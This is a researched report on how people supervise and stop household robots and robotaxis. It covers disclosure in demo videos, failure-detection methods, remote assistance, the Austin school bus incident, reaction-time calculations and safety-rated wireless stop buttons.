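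An operator helps the robot least when she only chooses the task. She says "empty the dishwasher", as any owner would, and the robot does the rest. She helps much more when she triggers each skill in turn (open the door, pull out the rack, lift the bowl), because she then judges whether each step has worked and whether the next is safe. If a child's hand is in the cutlery drawer, she doesn't trigger "close the drawer", and viewers never find out whether the robot's policy would have noticed the hand.

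A remote operator can also correct a grasp. When a bowl sticks, she takes over for two seconds, turns the robot's wrist and hands control back. If the robot needs this help 15 times an hour, a film of that hour can still look as smooth as one in which nobody intervened. But if the connection drops in a home, the robot has to deal with those problems alone.

People can also help after the robot has finished, by choosing which take to show. If a policy succeeds in one try out of ten, a company that films 20 tries has an 88% chance of getting at least one clean take, which would look just like the work of a reliable robot.

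Speeding up a video hides the robot's hesitation and distorts viewers' judgement of danger. At four times normal speed, an arm moving at 250 mm per second appears to cover a metre every second, so viewers can't tell how long a bystander would have to step back. Fast movement doesn't prove that a video was sped up, because Figure's "sport mode" makes the robot work faster than the people who taught it.

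A person may also watch with a stop button and never press it. The robot then controls its own movements, so the label "autonomous" is accurate. But a customer who gets the robot without that person may have less protection than the film suggests.

### Runs meant to prove autonomy

In May 2026, Figure went to unusual lengths to show that nobody was steering its robots. Scott Walter of the investment fund RoboStrategy had said humanoids would be of limited use until they could work an eight-hour shift at human pace. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, replied that his robots did so every day and promised a livestream for the next day, according to the Bulgarian news site Money.bg.

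On May 13 the robots stood at a conveyor belt in Figure's headquarters and turned small packages so that the barcodes faced down. They handled 230 packages in the first ten minutes, or one every 2.6 seconds. Figure extended the run past eight hours. The robots had sorted more than 28,000 packages after 24 hours, according to Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test*, and 88,000 after about 72 hours, according to OODA Loop. In a ten-hour contest during the run, a human worker beat them by 12,924 packages to 12,732, ForkLog reports.

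A continuous live broadcast leaves little room for choosing the best take or speeding up the film, so the run is good evidence that the robots can do this one task for days at nearly human speed. It is weaker evidence of reliability. Adcock claimed "zero failures" in the first 24 hours, but Money.bg reports that early in the stream a robot let a box pass the wrong way up, so he was apparently counting only breakdowns. The robots could also reset themselves when they got stuck and hand over to another robot for maintenance, and their reliability depends partly on how often they did so. Even 24 hours with no failures of any kind would be modest evidence, since a system that fails once every eight hours on average has about a one in 20 chance of running that long without a failure.

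The livestream couldn't show whether someone was steering the robot remotely, and many viewers suspected it, according to IEEE RAS's *Robots in Society, Business and Culture* (2026). Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoid robots sort packages without intervention* reports Adcock's reply that the robot lifts its left hand out of the way every time it turns left for packages. This regularity fits a policy better than a human operator, but the pattern would look the same if a person stepped in only for a few awkward packages.

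Figure also says that all the computing runs on the robots and needs no cloud connection. An outside observer could test this by cutting the robots' external connections for a few hours. eWeek's *Figure AI’s Robots Work 17-Hour Shift, Sort 22,000 Packages* points out that no independent auditor was involved. Figure had shown the same task in a one-hour video almost a year earlier, so the extra hours add little evidence about the robots' ability to do other work.

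Token Runner describes a less spectacular but more informative test that Figure ran in September 2026. The company tried its robot in 30 homes the robot had never seen, using one fixed version of the policy for each task. The robot succeeded in 56% of tries after pretraining on video of people, compared with 9% without it. If a person had to intervene for safety, Figure ended the try and counted it as a failure. These are the company's own measurements, but they include the 44% of tries that failed after pretraining, which a film of the best take would have hidden.

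The rule implies that someone stood ready to intervene. The success rate doesn't show how often she had to, because it counts a try she stopped to protect someone the same as a try in which the robot dropped a sock.

### What a useful disclosure would contain

A maker could publish the missing information in a few lines under each video:

- **Robot-hours:** how long the robots ran to produce the result, including failed tries.
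- **Intervention rate:** safety stops, corrected grasps and triggered skills, each counted separately.
- **Who could intervene:** how many people, whether beside the robot or at a distance, and whether they had a headset, a menu of skills or only a stop button.
- **Number of takes:** how many times the robot tried the task, and which try the video shows.
- **Playback speed:** how much faster than real time the film runs, and where it has cuts.

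An invented example for the dishwasher might read: "40 tries in 12 robot-hours. This is try 9, uncut, at normal speed. One operator watched from another building with a headset. She corrected 14 grasps and stopped the arm twice because someone was too close." A reader can calculate that the operator intervened every 45 minutes on average, including a safety stop every six hours. In a home where the robot works two hours a day, that would mean a safety stop every three days.

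Confirming the numbers would still require an outside observer or the robot's command logs. Makers also have a commercial reason to leave the numbers out, because a robot with 16 admitted interventions looks worse than a competitor's robot in a smooth film with no label.

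## How a robot calls for help and what answer it gets

Under 1X's plan for Expert Mode, nobody at the company watches a customer's kitchen between sessions. If the robot pulls at a stuck bowl for ten minutes, the company can learn of it only from the robot or the owner. The robot therefore needs a way to detect that it is failing. A policy doesn't include one, since it outputs the next movement whether or not the last one worked.

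The problem is worst with unfamiliar tasks. *SAFE* (2025) reports that vision-language-action models, robot policies that take written instructions, succeed 80–90% of the time on tasks they were trained on and 30–60% of the time on new ones.

### Where a warning can come from

One sign that a robot needs help is its policy's own uncertainty. Some policies assign a probability to each possible movement, and low probabilities suggest that the policy is unsure. Engineers can also have the policy generate its next movement ten times and measure how much the results differ. Many policies plan a short series of movements, carry out the first few and plan again, so software can check whether the old and new plans agree where they overlap. In *SAFE*'s tests, the probabilities did little better than chance on new tasks. Repeated sampling did better, but generating ten samples instead of one took 1.5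 times as long for one policy and 2.2 times as long for another.

Engineers also use past failures. They record many runs, label each one a success or a failure, and train a small network to tell them apart.

A second model can also watch the video and judge whether the task is going well. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) argue in *FailureSpot* that such a model detects a failure only once it is visible in the video, and that running a large model at every step takes a lot of computation. A warning at that point would come too late to save a falling bowl. But a separate model doesn't necessarily share the policy's confidence, so it may detect that the robot has pulled at the same angle twelve times.

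### KnowNo and its guarantee

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, an early method with a statistical guarantee, for robots whose plans come from a large language model. Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on it. The model receives the instruction and a text description of the scene, and writes four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability.

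Language models are often confident in wrong answers, so these probabilities can't be taken at face value. KnowNo corrects them with conformal prediction, a method that sets a threshold from cases whose right answer is known. The researchers used 400 such cases. For each they computed 1 minus the probability that the model had given to the right answer, so a high score means the model thought little of it. To tolerate an error rate ε, the method sorts the N scores and picks the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With N = 400 and ε = 0.15, that is the 341st. (The researchers used a slightly stricter ε so that the guarantee would hold with 99% confidence for their particular 400 cases.)

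In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q, where q is this score. If q is 0.7 and the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.35, both options pass the threshold of 0.3, and the robot asks a person to choose. If only one option passes, the robot acts without asking.

The method guarantees that the options it keeps include the right answer in at least 1 − ε of new cases, however poor the language model is. With a poorer model, the robot asks for help more often. In a kitchen test, the robot needed help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2, and the researchers calculated that it would need help in 86% with OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

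A real arm sorting toy food, with a target success rate of 75%, succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help at least once in 92% of the trials. In the kitchen test, the robot had the right plan in 87% of cases but finished the task in only 76%, because the guarantee covers the choice of step and not the grasp that follows. It would not cover a bowl stuck in a rack, for example. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the 400 cases it is based on and that the person answers correctly.

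### A detector that reads the policy's internal state

The detector in *SAFE* is better suited to a case like the stuck bowl, because it monitors the robot while it moves. At each step, a network of one or two layers takes as input the numbers in the policy's last internal layer, just before the policy turns them into a movement. The researchers had noticed that in failing runs from different tasks, these numbers ended up in the same region, which they call the "failure zone". The network outputs a value between 0 and 1, and one version of the detector adds up these values over the run. The detector takes less than a millisecond per step.

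The method sets the threshold using successful runs. For each moment, it takes their average score and adds a margin, chosen so that a new successful run stays below the threshold throughout with probability 1 − α. If α is 5%, at most one successful run in 20 should cause a false alarm. α does not limit how many failures the method misses. KnowNo instead limits errors and lets the number of questions grow.

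The researchers tested the detector in simulation and on a real arm, which did 13 tasks with 30 successful and 30 failed runs per task. They always held some tasks out of training. Their main measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the percent chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gets 50 and a perfect detector gets 100. On new tasks in simulation, the version that adds up its values averaged 78.

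That number doesn't depend on any threshold, but a company has to pick one. *SAFE* plots accuracy against the time of the alarm over a range of thresholds and doesn't recommend a single detection rate. The researchers marked when a person would say that a run had failed or needed help, and they report that alarms can come before that point. In their examples from the real arm, though, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or after the object had slipped out of the gripper.

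Ma and colleagues retested the same detector in simulation. The table gives the area under the curve for whole runs on new tasks with three openly available policies.

| Policy | *SAFE*, its own test | The same detector, retested by Ma and colleagues | Their own detector, FailureSpot |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 73.5 | 54.5 | 50.3 |
| π0 | 73.3 | 67.7 | 81.8 |
| π0-FAST | 80.4 | 69.5 | 82.6 |

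The retest was harder because Ma and colleagues trained on three of the ten tasks and tested on seven, whereas the original researchers trained on seven and tested on three. The newer setup is closer to a home, where most of what a robot encounters is new. Ma and colleagues were also promoting a competing method, though it did no better than chance on OpenVLA.

FailureSpot's advantage on the other two policies comes mostly from better labels. The older detector learns from runs labelled as failures from the first second, even while everything was still going well, so its alarms can come too early or too late. Ma and colleagues instead marked the moment when each failure began, for 15% of the training runs. At the most accurate threshold, their alarm came before the average true start of the failure, though some individual alarms may still have been late.

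Two further problems would show up in a home. The threshold in *SAFE* depends on how long the run has lasted, and *VLA-FAIL* (2026) rejects such thresholds for tasks that vary a lot in length, as emptying a dishwasher does. The alarm also gives the supervisor little idea of what is wrong. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tried to name the type of failure at the first alarm. On real-robot tasks that the detector hadn't seen, it was right 13 to 22% of the time, depending on the version, while guessing would have been right 20% of the time. The supervisor therefore has to work out the problem from the camera picture, which takes time.

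### From false alarms to calls per shift

We can assume that the robot from earlier, which picks up 400 objects a day and fails at two of them, does this in an eight-hour shift. We also assume that its detector is as good as the average of 78 above, and that the scores of successful and failed runs follow two bell curves of equal width. The real curves may differ, so the results are only a rough guide.

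| False alarms per 100 successful pick-ups | False alarms per minute | False calls per shift | Failures reported, of 2 | Failures missed, of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 20 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 80 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

If each robot raises a false alarm every two hours, a supervisor with 20 robots gets 80 false calls in an eight-hour shift, one every six minutes, and about four real ones. After a day of that, she will expect the next call to be false too. If the company raises the alarm threshold to reduce false calls, it will miss more failures, and it already misses about 36 of 40.

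Most missed failures are harmless, such as a sock left on the floor. But if one failure in 100 endangers someone, for instance because the robot puts a cracked glass back on the shelf, each robot in the first row has an unreported dangerous failure every 56 shifts, or roughly every 450 hours. Even in the last row, it has one every 1,000 hours. The limit for SIL 1 is one every 100,000 hours. A better detector would have to lengthen the robots' intervals about a hundredfold before a company could count the call for help as a safety function.

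### Advice and remote driving

The most detailed accounts of what happens after a call come from driverless cars and trucks. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) that its specialists can give a truck information or advice, for example about an unusual road closure, but cannot steer, brake or accelerate it. The truck acts on this input only when it finds a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck is supposed to remain safe anyway, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

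Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, works in a similar way. According to its *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo's agents don't watch the cars continuously. They answer requests, and the car may use or reject what they send. Waymo adds in its letter to Markey that a car may ask even when it could confidently proceed, and that the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent replies. False alarms waste less time this way because the car can keep working on the problem while it waits. A home robot could do the same with the bowl, as long as it can't break anything by trying.

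Tesla gives its operators more control. It says in its letter that they may change a car's path, nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it. They can take over only at 2 mph or less, although elsewhere in the letter Tesla says that direct control starts only from a standstill. The car enforces a limit of 10 mph while an operator is driving, and the system checks the connection and the car's condition before it accepts commands. Tesla's reason is that an operator can move a badly placed car without waiting for a field worker or the emergency services.

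When a person only advises a robot, the robot's own checks can catch the person's mistakes. But if the robot can't find a safe way to follow the advice, it stays where it is. Remote driving solves that problem, but it leaves the judgement to a person who sees the scene through a camera and after a delay. Waymo, which relies on advice, also has a tool that lets a remote agent move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

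Home robots use both kinds of help, and Tesla's conditions would also work well for teleoperation. The arms could stop before the operator takes over, move slowly while she has control, and reject her commands when the connection is poor.

Outsiders can't tell how much the cars depend on this help. All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

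### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires traffic to stop for a bus showing these signals, and an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. This account is from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report (HWY26FH007) by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator.

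Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car went past, an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

The car had stopped and asked the right question, and nothing had gone wrong until the answer arrived. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

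All seven companies had assured Markey that their systems would ignore dangerous advice, and his office thinks the incident casts doubt on this. Waymo's assurance was narrower. The company wrote in its letter that the car "is designed to refuse path suggestions that are unsafe". The agent in Novi answered a question of fact rather than suggesting a path, and the car had requested help because its software couldn't reliably read the signals. A car can check a suggested path against its sensor data and reject the path if it would hit a cyclist, but it is much harder for the car to reject an answer about something it couldn't determine itself.

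Waymo's claim may be true and still offer no protection in this case. Waymo also writes that the car can refuse any guidance "it deems unsafe", but this only works for dangers the software recognises. The office also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence or was seeing an outdated picture. The foreign-licensed agents Waymo describes work in the Philippines, not Michigan. The usual delay from a US centre is far too short for a stopped bus to be missing from the agent's picture, though the connection may have been worse that morning.

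A safer design would let the car accept "Yes, it's a school bus" from one person at once, because that answer only makes the car more careful. "No" removes a precaution, so the car could wait for a second agent to confirm it or for the bus to leave. Similarly, a kitchen robot that has stopped because it may have seen a child shouldn't start again on a single "all clear".

The Austin case was one of many. Texas officials had reported at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), and in December 2025 Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars to fix the problem. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, concludes that the recall did not fully fix it. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another pass in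 Austin on March 25.

### Wrong and confident

In Austin the car called for help because it was uncertain, and the person who answered was sure. It is worse when the robot is certain and a person would have had doubts, because then the robot doesn't call. If KnowNo's threshold leaves only one option and that option is the metal bowl, the robot puts it in the microwave without asking.

A failing robot's movements can look confident too. Ma and colleagues found that when π0 fails, it often repeats the same unsuccessful grasp, like the robot that kept pulling the stuck bowl at the same angle, and each plan agrees closely with the one before. They also trained a detector only on signs of trouble in the movements, such as inconsistent plans, freezing and wild swings. On new tasks it scored 74 for π0-FAST, which tends to swing about when it fails, but 30 for π0. A score below 50 means that the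 detector usually rated failing runs as healthier than successful ones.

Detectors trained on past failures can catch some of these cases, but they learn to recognize only failure at the task. Ma and colleagues label a moment as a failure when the robot no longer makes meaningful progress towards its goal. By that definition, a robot taking knives out of a dishwasher is not failing, even if a toddler is reaching into the rack beside it. Neither the policy's uncertainty nor the detector would trigger a call to the supervisor.

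A call would not always help, either. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit a child, who reported minor injuries. According to NTSB, the remote agent became involved after the collision, phoning 911 and later directing the car to the kerb. Waymo writes that requests for help are not meant for avoiding collisions. The toddler in the kitchen depends on the robot's protective stop, or on a supervisor who is already watching.

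## How long a remote person needs to stop a robot

Even a supervisor who is already watching can't stop a robot at the moment something goes wrong. Suppose a robot carries a laundry basket down a hallway and a toddler sits down in its path. The time until the robot stands still is a sum of seven delays:

T = detection + video delay + noticing + understanding + deciding + command delay + stopping

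The time needed to stop a robot remotely runs from the appearance of a hazard until the robot is in a safe state. If nobody is watching, detection includes the time software needs to recognise the problem. The video delay lasts until the picture or an alert reaches the supervisor's screen. The supervisor then has to understand the situation, for example that the robot won't go round a child, and decide what to do. The command delay lasts until the supervisor's order reaches the robot, and the stopping time is how long the robot takes to come to rest. Most studies of people measure noticing, understanding and deciding as a single time.

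### What the connection adds

The most detailed figures on connection delay come from companies that run self-driving vehicles, mainly robotaxis. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected their one-way delays, which average 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo reports 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines, and Nuro reports 200. May Mobility is among the fastest, at 100 to 140 milliseconds, but gives 500 as its worst case. Zoox's worst case is 333 milliseconds. Motional's delay is 300 milliseconds from the car to the agent and 80 back. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

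The connection delays a stop twice, once while the picture travels to the supervisor and once while her command travels to the robot. With Waymo's figures, the two delays add up to 0.3 seconds from an American centre and 0.5 seconds from the Philippines. If both matched May Mobility's worst case, they would add up to one second.

These link delays don't include the time the person takes to respond, and they probably also leave out the time the camera and screen take to process the picture. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the average time from the car's request to the agent's advice, including the agent's review, is "a matter of seconds". If the connection fails altogether, the robot has to stop itself when it no longer receives the heartbeat signal.

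### How long software takes to raise an alert

In *RoboMonitor* (2026), a failure detector took 180 to 200 milliseconds to evaluate each stretch of observations. On a real robot that packed reels, it caught 15 of 18 failures and raised no false alarms in 40 trials. It sent no alert for the other three failures, so it put no limit on how long they could go undetected.

Some failures take longer to recognise. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a system in which a large AI model monitors a simulated home robot's cameras at one frame per second. Every ten seconds, it reviews the last 30 seconds of images. The developers first tried a ten-second window, but trouble such as repeated failed grasps takes longer to develop. A hazard that begins just after one review is not reviewed for almost ten seconds. That delay hardly matters for a stuck bowl, but in the hallway the robot could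 walk 14 metres in that time.

An alert can also come too late for someone physically present. In road tests of two cars reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles*, the takeover alerts to the drivers came 0.47 and 0.56 seconds before the cars left the lane.

### How quickly people react

Most measurements come from drivers who sit in a self-driving car and take over when it asks them to. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on such takeovers. The time runs from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In an analysis of 520 cases in the review, study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72. For 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. Drivers respond faster when a collision is close and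 more slowly when they have been busy with another task. A minority of drivers take much longer than the average.

In simulator experiments, reaction time depends strongly on the situation. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, 30 participants reacted after 3.12 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.62. Claims Journal (2017) describes an experiment where 26 people drove at a simulated 70 mph in non-urgent conditions. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and a distracting task made them slower.

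A remote supervisor has a harder job than these drivers. Drivers can feel the car swerve and know which road they are on, but the supervisor starts with a two-dimensional image of a home she may never have seen. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, argue that remote operators' situation awareness differs significantly from that of ordinary drivers. Remote supervisors therefore probably need more time than drivers in cars.

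In an experiment reported by Newcastle University (2024), remote drivers at a workstation for driverless vehicles reacted 5.3 seconds later on average when a reading task had distracted them, and took 4.2 seconds longer over strategic decisions. The two delays may overlap. In a simulated control room, operators watching several cars took 13 seconds on average to decide whether a standby driver should step in (Highways News, *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*).

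Thirteen seconds may overstate how long people take to respond to an emergency. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, another study of remote monitoring, tested people with events that lasted 51 seconds on average, such as a car that stayed put after the light had turned green, which doesn't require a quick response. But people in a control room already have the pictures in front of them. A supervisor who answers an alert may take longer, because they must first open the right picture and the alert may have to wait until somebody is free.

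### Waiting to see whether the robot recovers

Part of the delay is deliberate, because supervisors wait to see whether the robot will free itself. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), Jiang, Sikka and colleagues had 27 people supervise a simulated robot that explored four tunnels and got stuck or lost its way at fixed points. Participants could help once per tunnel by giving the robot a new waypoint. The 11 novices stepped in earlier than the others. One participant with moderate experience waited 10 to 20 seconds after the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes solved such problems alone. Longer waits went with better results. The robot explored more of the tunnels after help from experienced people than after help from novices, although only five participants counted as experienced.

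In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people who knew teleoperation supervised a simulated robot while it learned three tasks. They also tended to take over when its progress stalled. Stalled progress is a useful cue for a stuck bowl, but not for a robot about to walk into a toddler, because its progress doesn't stall until it reaches her.

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) reports that a human supervising a car on simulated roads sometimes saw it slowly making a mistake and waited to see whether it would recover. In some cases the supervisor then took control too late to prevent a crash. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that people trust a policy more as it improves, which can lengthen the wait. A company whose robots rarely fail could therefore have slower supervisors than one whose robots fail often.

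### Attention over a shift

A supervisor who isn't paying attention may never notice the hazard. *Underload on the Road* summarises research on watching for rare signals, which goes back to studies of radar operators in the 1940s. Detection falls mostly in the first 15 minutes, then levels off for the next 30 to 90 minutes. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a 15% fall over 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

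The decline is more likely when signals are rare, and real hazards should be very rare. At the earlier example's rate of one hazard in 1,000 hours, a supervisor who watches one robot full-time sees a hazard about every 25 weeks. If she catches 99 of 100 hazards when fresh, she catches 84 after a 15% decline. She then misses one about every 6,300 hours instead of every 100,000.

Sixty licensed drivers who monitored the road from a simulated automated car also missed hazards more often the longer they drove, according to Rice University's *warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019). The car hadn't detected these hazards. Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024) report a related finding in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*. In *Vigilance and Automation*, Wohleber et al. (2019) consider declining attention a possible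 operational problem for people who supervise several drones.

If the same holds for robots, the Tau operator's attention is most at risk while the robot mops by itself.

Breaks help, but they are usually far apart. May Mobility's letter to Markey describes a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Interiano writes that Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks. Workers at both companies mostly answer requests, which is less monotonous than watching a robot. A supervisor watching a robot on May Mobility's schedule would spend the last hour of every 75 minutes past the point where most of the decline has happened.

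### A robot walking at 1.4 metres per second

The laundry robot walks at 1.4 metres per second, an ordinary human pace. The table uses Waymo's American figure for the link delay. For reaction times, it uses the drivers' average of 2.7 seconds for the watching supervisor, which is generous because nothing prompts her, the control room's 13 seconds for the supervisor who answers an alert, and *RoboMonitor*'s 0.2 seconds for the software. It assumes that the robot slows evenly to a halt within one second, about as long as ABB's industrial controller takes before it cuts the power.

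| Delay in seconds | Supervisor already watching | Supervisor answering an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0 | 0.2 |
| Video or alert delay | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Noticing, understanding and deciding | 2.7 | 13 |
| Command delay | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Stopping | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4.0 | 14.5 |

When the supervisor is watching, the robot walks 4.2 metres before it starts to brake and another 0.7 metres while it brakes, 4.9 metres in all. If she reacts in 1.14 seconds, the average from the car manufacturers, the total falls to 2.7 metres. If she relies on the alert instead of watching, the robot covers 19.6 metres.

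A faster connection would make little difference to either distance. Moving the supervisor to the Philippines adds 28 centimetres, while halving the 13 seconds would save about nine metres.

The 19.6 metres apply only if the robot keeps walking after raising the alert, and it shouldn't. If its software can recognise the problem well enough to call someone, it can also stop. In the hallway it would halt after about a metre, and the 13 seconds would only be a delay. According to Motional's letter, a robotaxi first comes to a safe stop and then asks for help. Experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) described a similar order. The car notifies the operator while bringing itself to a safe state, and the operator usually takes over once it has stopped.

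A robot with frequent false alarms would be nearly useless if it stopped every time it detected a possible problem. It could instead slow to 250 mm per second while it waits for the remote person's command, and would travel a little over three metres before the command arrived.

If the robot's software mistakes the toddler for a pile of laundry, it sends no alert, and only a supervisor who is already watching can help. Even if she is looking at the right video stream, the robot still needs those 4.9 metres to stop. In *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026), test participants had six video streams for two robots, three from each.

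### An arm close to a person

Suppose the robot is putting plates away and its hand is ten centimetres from a child's face, moving towards it at 250 mm per second. It will touch her in 0.4 seconds. The link alone takes 0.3 seconds with Waymo's American delay and 0.5 seconds with its overseas delay. Even the lowest study average that Liang and colleagues report, 0.69 seconds, is longer than 0.4 seconds, so the hand would touch her before a remote person could react.

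The table below shows how far the robot and the arm move before they stop. The lower figures for people use 1.14 seconds and the higher ones 2.7 seconds. The table assumes that an onboard protective stop reacts within 0.1 seconds and that the slow arm brakes in another 0.1 seconds.

| Who or what triggers the stop | Robot walking at 1.4 m/s | Arm moving at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Onboard protective stop | 0.8 m | 4 cm |
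| Bystander holding a stop button | 2.3 to 4.5 m | 30 to 69 cm |
| Remote supervisor already watching | 2.7 to 4.9 m | 37 to 76 cm |
| Remote supervisor answering an alert | 19.6 m | 3.4 m, far beyond the arm's reach |

Only the protective stop halts the arm within ten centimetres. When a watching supervisor stops it, the arm can travel up to 76 centimetres, so she would have to press the button almost as soon as the arm began to reach.

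A bystander doesn't depend on the remote link, but this saves him only 0.3 seconds, or 42 centimetres at walking pace. He is probably also faster than the remote supervisor because he sees the whole room and watches only one robot, and he can pull the child away. But if he has to hold a button for the whole visit, his attention will fade like the supervisor's.

### Slow, light and soft robots

Makers of home robots can argue that their machines are slow, light and soft, so a few seconds of contact do no harm. Speed matters most because impact energy grows with its square. A 35 kg robot, the weight of Tau's, carries about 34 joules at 1.4 metres per second and 1.1 joules at 0.25 metres per second. Padding spreads the remaining energy over a larger area of skin.

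The reply is sound for a bare robot hand that brushes against a child. But in that case the robot's body protects her, and she would be just as safe with no supervisor.

A soft, slow robot can still cause harm through what it holds or does. Its padded hand can carry a knife or spill boiling water, and a 35 kg robot that normally moves slowly falls fast. A hand that gently closes a drawer on a child's fingers keeps pressing until something stops it. That harm grows with each second, so a remote person can reduce it, but if the robot only freezes, it may still hold the drawer shut.

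Makers could also slow the arm until a remote person had time to stop it. To give a watching supervisor three seconds before the arm travels ten centimetres, it would have to move at 33 mm per second. For the robot that moves 400 objects a day, with two 60-centimetre movements for each, the movements alone would then take four hours. To give a supervisor time to answer an alert, the arm would have to move at about 7 mm per second, and the same movements would take 18 hours.

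### Which hazards leave enough time

It is useful to compare the time a person needs to stop the robot with the time available before the hazard causes harm. The times in the second column are plausible values for one example of each hazard, not measurements.

| Hazard | Time until harm | Supervisor already watching | Supervisor answering an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water from a leaking hose spreads towards the next room | 10 minutes | Yes | Yes |
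| Robot blocks the only exit | Minutes, fewer in a fire | Yes | Usually |
| Robot walks towards the wrong room, 10 m away | 7 seconds | Usually | No |
| Toddler runs towards a moving arm | 3 seconds | Sometimes | No |
| Bowl slides off a 90 cm counter | 0.4 seconds | No | No |
| Arm is 10 cm from a face | 0.4 seconds | No | No |

The average response time is a poor cutoff for deciding which hazards to leave to a remote supervisor. If a hazard leaves 13 seconds to respond and the supervisor needs 13 on average, she will often be late. Some drivers took more than 25 seconds when nothing was urgent, so a cautious designer would rely on an alerted supervisor only for hazards that leave a minute or more. That time also includes any delay between the start of the hazard, such as a hose beginning to leak, and the alert. A detector trained on failed grasps may not react to water, in which case nobody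 is alerted until the owner comes home.

Stopping the robot often doesn't fix a slow hazard. A robot stopped in a doorway still blocks the exit, and stopping it doesn't shut off running water. The supervisor has to steer the robot aside, or phone the owner and explain where the water valve is.

Designers can also give people more time. A robot that halts at a bedroom door and waits for approval loses perhaps 13 seconds, but a late answer then does no harm. Lifting bowls only over the counter, not the floor, removes one of the half-second hazards. For the arm beside the child's face, the robot needs either an onboard sensor that stops the arm earlier or a speed and force low enough that contact doesn't injure her.

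## How a safety-rated wireless stop works

In the hallway example, sending the supervisor's command took only 0.15 seconds of the four needed to stop the robot, assuming the command arrived. Radio messages sometimes get lost, and a supervisor has no time to resend a stop command when a robot is walking towards a toddler. A safety-rated wireless stop consists of a button, a radio link and a receiver, which engineers design and assess so that the robot stops even if one of them fails.

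### From the button to the motors

Suppose the toddler's father has such a button on his belt. When he presses it, two electrical contacts open. Either one is enough to signal the stop, so the button still works if the other has welded shut. The transmitter's electronics compare the two, and if one is open and the other closed, the transmitter sends a stop and stays out of service until somebody repairs it.

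The transmitter then sends a short coded message containing the stop command, a running number, its own identity and a check code. It repeats the message because any single copy may get lost. On the robot, a receiver checks the message, typically with two processors that monitor each other, and switches off two outputs.

The outputs lead to a safety relay or a safety controller. A safety relay has two contacts in series in the motors' power line, so opening either one cuts the power. Many newer motor drives instead have a safety input that blocks the current that produces torque but leaves the drive's electronics on. In a category 1 stop, the relay or safety input acts only after the robot has braked.

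Every part of this chain is duplicated except the radio link, which can still be fast. *Measurements of the Safety Function Response Time* (2024) reports laboratory tests of such a chain, in which the signal from a stop button or a light barrier crossed a short-range industrial radio link and a private 5G network. More than 99% of the signals took effect in under 99 milliseconds. The slowest took 113.5 milliseconds, in which time the laundry robot would walk 16 centimetres.

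The robot's own reaction takes longer. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) adds up the delays for a humanoid that has to stop when a person crosses a light curtain:

T = light curtain + input + safety controller + radio transmission + reception on the robot + mechanical stop

In the worst case, the whole stop takes about 1.1 seconds. The mechanical stop took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds on video, which leaves about 0.1 seconds for all the other steps.

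### Why silence has to stop the robot

If the transmitter sent a message only when somebody pressed the button, the robot could not tell whether the battery was flat or nobody had pressed the button. The user would discover the fault only when they pressed the button and nothing happened.

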